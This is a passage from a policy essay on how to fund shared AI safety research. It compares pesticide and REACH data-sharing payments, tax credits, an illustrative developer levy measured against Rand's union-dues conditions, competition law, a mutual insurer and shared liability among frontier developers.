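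For a new active ingredient, the company that did the original tests has exclusive use of the results for ten years after registration. Competitors can then cite those results without permission, but they must offer to pay. The same rule applies to other test results, without the ten-year wait. The duty to pay ends 15 years after the original company submitted the results.

If after 90 days the two companies haven't agreed on a price or a way to settle it, either can request binding arbitration. The EPA doesn't delay the new registration in the meantime, so the original company can't use the dispute to keep a competitor out. A newcomer that refuses to take part or to pay the arbitrator's award loses its registration, and an original company that refuses to take part loses its right to payment. ELR's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002) reports a federal court ruling that such awards are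 enforceable.

The rule for pesticides already on the market is closer to Rand's. If the EPA decides that it needs more evidence about a pesticide, every company that has registered it gets 90 days to show that it is obtaining the evidence, either alone or with others. Companies that share the cost can all rely on the results. If a company does nothing, the EPA can suspend its registration, which stops it from selling the pesticide while its competitors pay for the tests.

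The European Union has similar rules for industrial chemicals, partly to reduce testing on animals. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, requires a company to ask the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) whether anyone has already registered the same substance. If so, the newcomer can't repeat tests on vertebrate animals and has to request the existing results. The companies must try to agree on a fair price. If they fail, ECHA can let the newcomer use the results once the newcomer proves it has paid a share of the cost. Twelve years after a company submits a study, others can use its summary for free.

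Under REACH, companies have to pay only for information they need for their own registration. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) added that data-sharing agreements must itemize costs and generally provide for refunds to earlier companies when another joins. If companies can't agree on how to divide the cost, they pay equal shares. ECHA's *Typical cost elements in data sharing* says the company leading a joint registration isn't supposed to profit from it.

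Charging AI developers for the research they use has clear advantages. A developer that gained nothing from a study wouldn't have to pay for it, which would largely remove the complaint of the developer that pays $20 million and gets back $15 million. Foreign companies would also have to pay if they wanted to sell in the same market.

Charging developers for using other companies' safety evidence would require a law that bars the release of any frontier model without approval and makes approval depend on specified evidence of safety. The regulator would also have to accept other companies' evidence where it was relevant and make payment a condition of using it. Hassabis's proposal would eventually make developers pass tests before release, but it does not address the use of other companies' evidence.

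Suppose a developer spends $12 million to show that a particular filter removes dangerous biological information from training data without making a model less useful. A second developer uses the same filter, cites the study and pays the first $6 million. A third does the same and pays $4 million, split equally between the first two. Each has then paid a net $4 million, and none has had to repeat the work.

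But AI models differ much more than two batches of the same chemical. A filter that works for one developer may fail for another with different training data, so the regulator might want a new study anyway. The closest equivalent to a copied pesticide is a product built on another company's downloadable model. Its maker could cite the original developer's tests and pay a share of their cost. Those results might still not hold, because a little further training on harmful material can undo many safeguards, as the *Singapore Consensus* warns.

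Published research would be harder to charge for. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* allows companies to cite articles in the public literature and government studies without permission or payment. If AI followed the same rule, a developer that published its safety research could lose the right to charge for it, and so would have a good reason to keep it secret. A better rule for AI would preserve the right to payment after publication. Developers would then have to declare which safety methods they used, and some would no doubt claim to have developed them independently.

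Charging for research also gives companies a reason not to use it. A developer might do without a published filter to avoid the fee, even though its use of the filter would cost no one else anything. Pesticide makers can't avoid paying by skipping the tests, because they need the evidence to sell their products. Unless an AI regulator were similarly strict, charging for good safety methods could make them less common. Ten years of exclusive use would be even worse, since a developer could keep a rival from using evidence that makes models safer.

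A company can collect only for research that someone else wants to cite, so it earns nothing from failed projects or from exploratory work whose use isn't yet clear. Sharing only the cost of successful studies gives a developer little reward for taking this risk. Some American pesticide companies have argued that newcomers should also pay for the commercial value of the data. That would encourage more research but make it more expensive for small companies to enter the market.

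Small companies have had trouble under REACH even without such payments. The European Commission admitted in 2016 that data sharing had fallen short of expectations and that smaller firms had suffered most. AI developers would probably find it even harder to agree, because they would have to settle which studies applied to which models as well as how much the studies cost. Charging developers for use works best for expensive, fairly standard evidence that several of them need. Most other shared research would require money in advance.

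### Taxpayers and tax credits

General taxation could provide that money. In the extended example, the public receives at least 60% of the benefit, so there is a good case for making it pay part of the cost. Nobody would have to calculate how much each company benefited, and a developer couldn't gain an advantage over its rivals by refusing to contribute. A publicly funded laboratory could also study questions that developers would rather avoid.

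The main objection to public funding is that taxpayers would be paying to reduce dangers that profitable companies created. Public research also has to compete with hospitals, schools and defence in every budget. And countries could still free ride on one another, since one government's published research would help people everywhere. Governments sometimes solve this by sharing the cost, as the United States, Russia and others did for the International Space Station. Bucknall and colleagues also mention ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, but note that it is nine years behind schedule.

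With a tax credit, companies would still do the research, and public money would cover part of the cost. ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit for companies that spend more on AI safety and security research than they did the year before. They would have to publish their findings, except for details too sensitive to release, and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years.

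The publication requirement is the best part of the plan, because taxpayers would be buying research that others could use. But a 25% credit is far too small to solve the free-rider problem in the five-developer example. As with matching grants, taxpayers would have to cover 60% of the cost for a developer to break even, or 85% if a dollar of research was worth only $0.15 to the developer. A 25% credit changes a developer's decision only when a dollar of research is worth between $0.75 and $1 to it, and such research already nearly pays for itself.

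Comparing each year's spending with the year before also gives companies a reason to alternate between lower and higher spending. If the credit covers only the increase, a company that raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million receives $10 million, but gets nothing the next year for spending $140 million again. It could collect more credit by dropping back to $100 million and raising its spending again the year after. A fixed starting point, such as average spending over several years before the credit began, would prevent this. The list of eligible subjects also includes data privacy and the ways people work with AI, which many companies would study for commercial reasons.

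Eyal and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI, and tax penalties that grow if a company fails to comply. The penalties would fund public safety research. This follows the principle that those who create the risk should pay, but it would be an unreliable way to fund a laboratory, because the laboratory's income would fall as more companies complied. If every company met the rules, there would be no penalties to fund research into dangers the rules had missed.

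Developers and taxpayers could instead share the cost, through a levy and general taxation. In the earlier case, where each developer gains only $0.15 from a dollar of research, each could pay $10 million while taxpayers contribute $50 million. The fund would still spend $100 million. Each developer would gain $5 million after paying the levy, and the public would gain $250 million after paying its part. Someone who thinks developers should pay because they create the danger would call the $50 million a subsidy to the companies responsible. But the developers would have a reason to vote for this levy, whereas at $20 million each they would all vote against it.

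## A levy on AI developers tested against Rand's conditions

Splitting the cost with taxpayers would help developers that gain too little from shared research to justify the full fee, but it would not settle who spends the money. At Ford, Rand could give the dues to Local 200, a union most workers had already chosen. AI developers have no such body, and their business doesn't require one.

### What the bargaining agent did

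Ford workers paid for a benefit that Local 200 produced by negotiating with the company. A research fund has no employer to negotiate with, and it can run experiments without signing agreements on anyone's behalf. Developers would also be free to ignore the results. A Ford worker received the union wage automatically, but a safety method helps a developer only if its engineers adopt it.

Rand also wanted a strong union because he thought employers usually had the upper hand. In paragraph 7 he wrote that "hunger is more imperious than passed dividends", meaning that workers can't go without wages for as long as shareholders can go without dividends. AI developers are not the weaker side of any comparable relationship, and an association of the leading ones would add to the power they already have. This part of Rand's argument therefore counts against guaranteeing the association an income.

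Local 200 also answered to the workers. In paragraph 13, Rand described their power to choose another agent as their legal protection against an irresponsible union. Under his terms, a new agent would take over the existing contract as if it had signed it, so the workers could replace the union and keep what it had won.

The government is probably the closest equivalent in AI to the employer that a union bargains with. A developers' association could negotiate safety rules with the government, much as drug companies negotiate the fees their regulator charges them. But compulsory fees would then pay for lobbying, and a developer that wanted stricter rules might have to fund lobbying for weaker ones.

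### An illustrative levy

Here is an invented levy for the United States, which borrows from the farm, gas and accounting schemes:

| Question | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | Any company, American or foreign, that has a frontier model and earns at least $500 million a year from AI in the United States |
| On what base? | 0.1% of that revenue |
| Who collects? | The tax authority. Cloud companies deduct the levy when they sell access to another company's models. |
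| What may it fund? | Safety methods and tests that any developer could use, but not lobbying, advertising or the coordination of product releases. The results are public unless publishing them would be dangerous. |
| Who runs it? | A non-profit research institute. Payers can join it at no extra cost, and members elect four of its nine directors. A federal agency appoints the other five and approves the budget. |
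| Who votes on the rate? | Every payer, member or not, every three years. The rate must stay between 0.05% and 0.2%. |

Suppose five developers earn $50 billion, $30 billion, $15 billion, $4 billion and $1 billion from AI in the United States. The levy would raise $100 million a year, the same as the fund in the earlier example, but the bills would range from $1 million to $50 million. A company that earned nothing from AI because it gave its models away would pay nothing, however capable the models were.

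| Rand's condition | The illustrative levy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defined bargaining unit | The law defines who pays. | Met |
| Admitted common benefit | Nobody has yet admitted to benefiting. | Repairable |
| Agent chosen by majority and replaceable | The agency appoints most directors, and payers can't choose another institute. | Missing |
| Fee equal to members' dues | Members and non-members pay the same rate. | Met |
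| Open membership | Any payer can join. | Met |
| Collection at source | Cloud companies deduct part of the levy, and developers pay the rest themselves. | Repairable |
| Duties, with the fee at risk | The law limits spending but sets no penalty for bad work. | Repairable |
| Non-members' vote on strikes | There is no equivalent of a strike. | Missing |

Ford's payroll showed who was in the bargaining unit, but a list of frontier developers would need regular revision, because a test score that only the leaders reach this year may be ordinary next year. The agency could publish a new list each year and hear appeals. Some companies would dispute their place on it, but labour boards handle similar disputes about which workers belong in a unit.

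The common benefit is harder to establish for a new fund, which would have achieved nothing yet, whereas Rand could point to what the union had already achieved. Congress could let the levy expire after five years unless independent reviewers found that developers were using the research. Adoption of the fund's methods by objectors would be better evidence than Rand had, because it would come from those paying the levy, while his came from the payers' employer.

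The levy meets the condition on equal fees, although the largest developer pays 50 times as much as the smallest. The difference is fair if a developer's benefit rises with its revenue. If each of the five developers gained $40 million, as in the earlier example, the largest would have a net loss of $10 million and the others would have a net gain.

Collecting the levy is a minor problem. The check-off saved union officials from having to collect dues from thousands of workers every month, whereas the tax authority would bill only a handful of companies. If a company refused to pay, the government could delay the review of its next model, the same remedy already suggested for a standards body.

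Rand's penalty for a union that neglected its duties was to stop the dues for a few months. Stopping the levy would interrupt experiments and save the developers money, giving any company that disliked the research a reason to look for violations. It would be better to keep collecting the levy and give the money to a different institute. If the agency invited rival bids every five years, the institute could lose its income without any developer gaining from its failure.

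Rand let non-members vote on strikes because a strike could cost them weeks of pay. The equivalent for AI developers would be an agreement to stop training or releasing models for a time. The levy can't fund such an agreement, so its payers have nothing equivalent to vote on. If a later law let the institute call a pause, every developer bound by it should get a vote, because it too could lose income.

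That leaves the most serious gap, the missing agent. Competitive bidding would make the institute replaceable, but only the agency could replace it.

### Five unequal votes

Letting the developers elect all nine directors would bring the institute closer to a union. With so few payers of such different sizes, though, it is hard to find a fair way to count their votes:

| Voting rule | Who can win a vote |
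|---|---|
| One vote per developer | Any three developers |
| One vote per dollar paid | The largest developer and any one other |
| One vote per dollar paid, up to 30 million votes | Any two of the three largest |

If each developer had one vote, the three smallest could control the fund while paying $20 million of its $100 million budget. They could also vote to double the levy rate, and the two largest would then pay $160 million of a $200 million budget.

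Weighting votes by payment gives the largest developer a veto, because the other four together have only half the votes. The developer that pays $30 million has no more power than the one that pays $1 million, since either can give the largest developer the extra votes it needs and neither can win without it. Capping the largest developer's votes removes its veto, but the two smallest can then never affect the result. Australian wool growers can weight votes by payment without these problems because there are tens of thousands of them.

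Another possibility is to require approval from a majority of developers and from developers who pay a majority of the money. This would stop the small companies from increasing the large ones' bills, but the largest could still block any change.

Open membership would give a dissenting developer one vote in five for directors, compared with one in 9,500 for a dissenter at Ford. But the developer would have to persuade its competitors, while the dissenter at Ford was trying to persuade colleagues who wanted much the same things and had little to gain from his failure. If the developer built its models in an unusual way and wanted research on the risks of that method, the other four could refuse every year and might be glad to see it struggle. To make a convincing case, it might also have to tell them about its weaknesses.

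A dissenter might benefit more from controlling some of its own money. If each payer could send a quarter of its levy to any approved research body, the developer that pays $4 million could spend $1 million a year on the question its rivals had rejected.

### A statutory board

The government could instead appoint the whole board. This would suit a levy that charges developers for the risk they create, since the public would then have the better claim to choose the research. Government appointment would also have a stronger legal basis.

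In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court case about the telephone subsidy fund, the challengers argued that the private non-profit estimating the fund's costs was in effect setting a tax. Every quarter, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue. The result for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, so a company expecting $100 million of the relevant revenue owed $25.2 million.

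Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared the telephone fund with two cases about coal. In 1936 the Court had struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they bound. Four years later, it upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. Kagan found the telephone fund similar to the later case because the FCC appoints the non-profit's directors, approves its budget, hears appeals against its decisions and has the final say on the charge. She thought it didn't matter that the FCC seldom changed the non-profit's estimates.

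If an association of AI developers set a levy for the whole industry by majority vote, it would look uncomfortably like the coal producers of 1936. Congress has let farmers vote on their levies, but when the voters are a handful of direct competitors, it would be safer for the agency to treat their vote on the rate as advice. American law therefore discourages the most obvious way to make the institute more like a union, which is to let a majority of payers decide for everyone.

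The ruling also bears on the size of the levy. The telephone law requires the FCC to raise "sufficient" money, and Kagan read this as a maximum as well as a minimum because the law specifies who should receive the subsidies and limits them to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. It is much harder to say how much safety research is sufficient. Congress would do better to list the kinds of research the levy could fund and set a maximum rate. The Court rejected the challengers' argument that every such law needs a numerical limit, but one would be a sensible precaution.

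An official board could also make the levy easier to defend against a developer that objected to funding the institute's publications, though the researchers would lose some independence. The board's main weakness is its lack of accountability to the developers that pay the levy. The same agency would appoint the directors, approve the budget and judge the results, so a developer that thought the money was wasted would have to complain to the agency that had approved the spending.

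### An industry body and competition law

Developers could avoid government control by setting up a fund themselves, perhaps through the planned Standards Authority, but they would then risk breaching competition law. American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

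A joint laboratory would normally get this gentler treatment. The danger is that its members might make harmful agreements while running it, for example on how little each needs to spend on safety or when they will all adopt an expensive safeguard. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

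Federal guidelines used to include a presumption in favour of collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, as quoted in *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in late 2024 and invited comments on new ones until April 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, wants to restore the 20% limit and raise it to 25% for joint research. Neither limit would help a fund that included all the leading AI developers, and leaving most of them out would do little to reduce free riding.

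Commentators disagree about how much competition law prevents. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* calls fear of that law a central reason that developers don't cooperate more. It cites testimony from the head of the Frontier Model Forum that members had not even discussed how to stop foreign companies from training models on their models' answers. The article also argues that the notification process for joint research ventures is too formal for engineers who need to exchange warnings quickly. That formality is much less of a problem for a research fund, which would have contracts and a budget anyway. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than people assume.

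The Just Security article comes from people who helped develop the proposal behind a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance in good faith to address certain dangers, including biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI. Payments to a research fund might count as assistance, though the bill mainly concerns urgent security threats. It would also protect agreements to delay a model, if the companies notified the Justice Department first.

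Such a delay is the closest thing developers have to a strike, but their legal position differs sharply from that of Ford's workers. American competition law exempts ordinary union bargaining and strikes, but not agreements between companies to hold back a product. Officials seem unwilling to grant companies an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FCC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging".

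Most of the specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One doubted that courts could accept safety as a justification. In 1978, the Supreme Court had rejected an engineers' society's argument that it should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because low bids led to dangerous buildings.

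A levy set by law avoids much of this difficulty, because a company that pays it hasn't agreed on a price with anyone. The institute's meetings would still bring rivals together, which is a good reason to keep most of its directors independent and forbid it to discuss release dates.

### A mutual insurer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a mutual for frontier AI, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Like a union, a mutual has members and collects money from them. The paper's author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the paper.

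Under Trout's plan, a few leading developers would each have to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes, including several that insurers usually refuse to cover. A developer could not buy this insurance from a subsidiary that insured only its parent, since the subsidiary would have little reason to demand more care. Trout expects ordinary insurers to be unwilling to write policies much larger than $500 million, so the developers would have to form a mutual insurer. If they failed to, the government could make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price.

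The mutual would have to pay for its members' accidents, so it would have reason to inspect those members and fund research that made accidents less likely. Trout describes the requirement as "forcing buy-in to a joint venture on safety R&D". Few other frontier developers would remain outside the mutual and benefit from the research without helping to fund it.

American nuclear power offers a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants, and it later became closely linked to their mutual insurer. An operator must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the insurer, and the inspection results affect its premium. The institute relies mostly on peer pressure, but it once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout considers this system unusually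 effective. But the regulator can also withdraw a plant's licence, so insurance doesn't fully explain the system's effectiveness. Before Three Mile Island, the operators also had liability insurance from a different, shareholder-owned insurer, and it did not prevent the accident.

A mutual would probably fund too little research on the worst disasters. A project that reduces the yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand is worth $500 million a year to society. If the mutual would pay at most $2 billion, though, the project saves it only $2 million a year in expected claims. Members might support the research anyway to protect their own assets and the industry's reputation. Trout accepts that an insurer would not pay for speculative new ways of building AI unrelated to its members' existing products.

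Premiums would be hard to set too, since insurers have almost no record of losses. Trout replies that an insurer could require particular safeguards and base its prices on rough measures such as a company's size. Such prices might discourage reckless growth, but they would do little to reward a careful company. If courts only ask whether a developer followed normal industry practice, a sole insurer could also save money by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

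The mutual also departs from Rand on membership, the point he cared about most, because buying a policy makes a developer a member. If there were only one mutual and it expelled a company, that company could not meet the insurance requirement, much as a worker expelled from the union in a union shop would lose the job. Letting developers buy the same cover from any strong independent insurer would solve this in principle, but Trout doubts that one would offer it.

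### Shared liability for disasters

Developers might also fund research willingly if they had to pay for one another's disasters. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier developers should cover the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

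If a developer caused $100 billion of damage and could pay only $20 billion, its rivals would owe the other $80 billion. A rival that accounted for 5% of the group's combined risk would owe $4 billion for an accident it had no part in. Friedman expects this shared liability to make developers watch one another, form mutuals and share tools for controlling AI. Rand similarly gave Local 200 a financial reason to restrain wildcat strikers.

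Liability would certainly give developers a reason to share a safety tool they already had, since sharing costs little and could save them billions. But it might not give them enough reason to pay to develop one. In the less favourable version of the earlier example, a dollar of research was worth $0.15 to each of five developers and $3 to the public. Even if liability shifted the whole $3 onto the developers in equal shares, each would gain only $0.75 from a dollar it spent. Each would still prefer to let the others pay, although it would now have a strong reason to vote for a levy.

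Shared liability could also make developers less careful, because their rivals would pay part of the cost of an accident. Friedman's main answer is to charge the rivals only after the responsible company has run out of money. He also suggests treating their payments as loans. But the formula measures size more than care, so a large developer would save little by being cautious. The scheme also depends on courts holding developers liable, which may be difficult when a criminal misuses a model. Rivals would need access to each other's secrets to monitor one another properly. Friedman suggests exempting their safety agreements from competition law, but such an exemption would be hard to obtain at present.

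Trout's mutual and Friedman's shared liability both change what developers stand to lose, and could make a levy easier to pass. But neither provides a bargaining agent, so someone would still have to choose the research to fund.

### Would companies cut their own safety work?

A levy would achieve little if developers paid for it out of their own safety budgets, however well the institute chose its projects. If the fund raised $100 million and the five developers cut $100 million of in-house safety work, total safety spending would not change. No AI levy exists, so any estimate of this effect has to rest on theory.

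The effect on developers' in-house spending would depend largely on what the fund bought. A developer would have good reason to stop running a biological test if the institute began running the same one. It would have much less to cut if the institute studied basic questions that no company would pay to answer alone. Some shared research might increase in-house spending, because a company needs its own engineers to adapt a published method to its models.

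Replacing in-house work with shared work can still benefit the group. Suppose a developer drops a secret project because the fund now covers the subject, and the project was worth $1.20 to that developer for every dollar spent. In the original example, a dollar of shared research is worth $2 to the five developers together, so the group gains $0.80 for each dollar moved to shared research. The shared version might be worse, though, if the institute's researchers couldn't study unreleased models.

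A greater danger is that executives would treat safety as a single budget and subtract the levy from it, whatever the fund was studying. Congress could forbid developers to reduce their own safety spending, but developers could get around the rule by relabelling other research as safety work. Letting them deduct in-house work from the levy would reward the same relabelling. A more useful rule would make each developer publish the share of its research computing that goes to safety, as Anthropic did for one week, so that a sharp fall after the levy began would at least be visible.

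Voluntary contributions would probably fall more, since a company that pays a compulsory levy has an easy excuse to stop giving. But the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have together raised well under $100 million from all their backers, so a levy that raised that much every year would more than replace those contributions.
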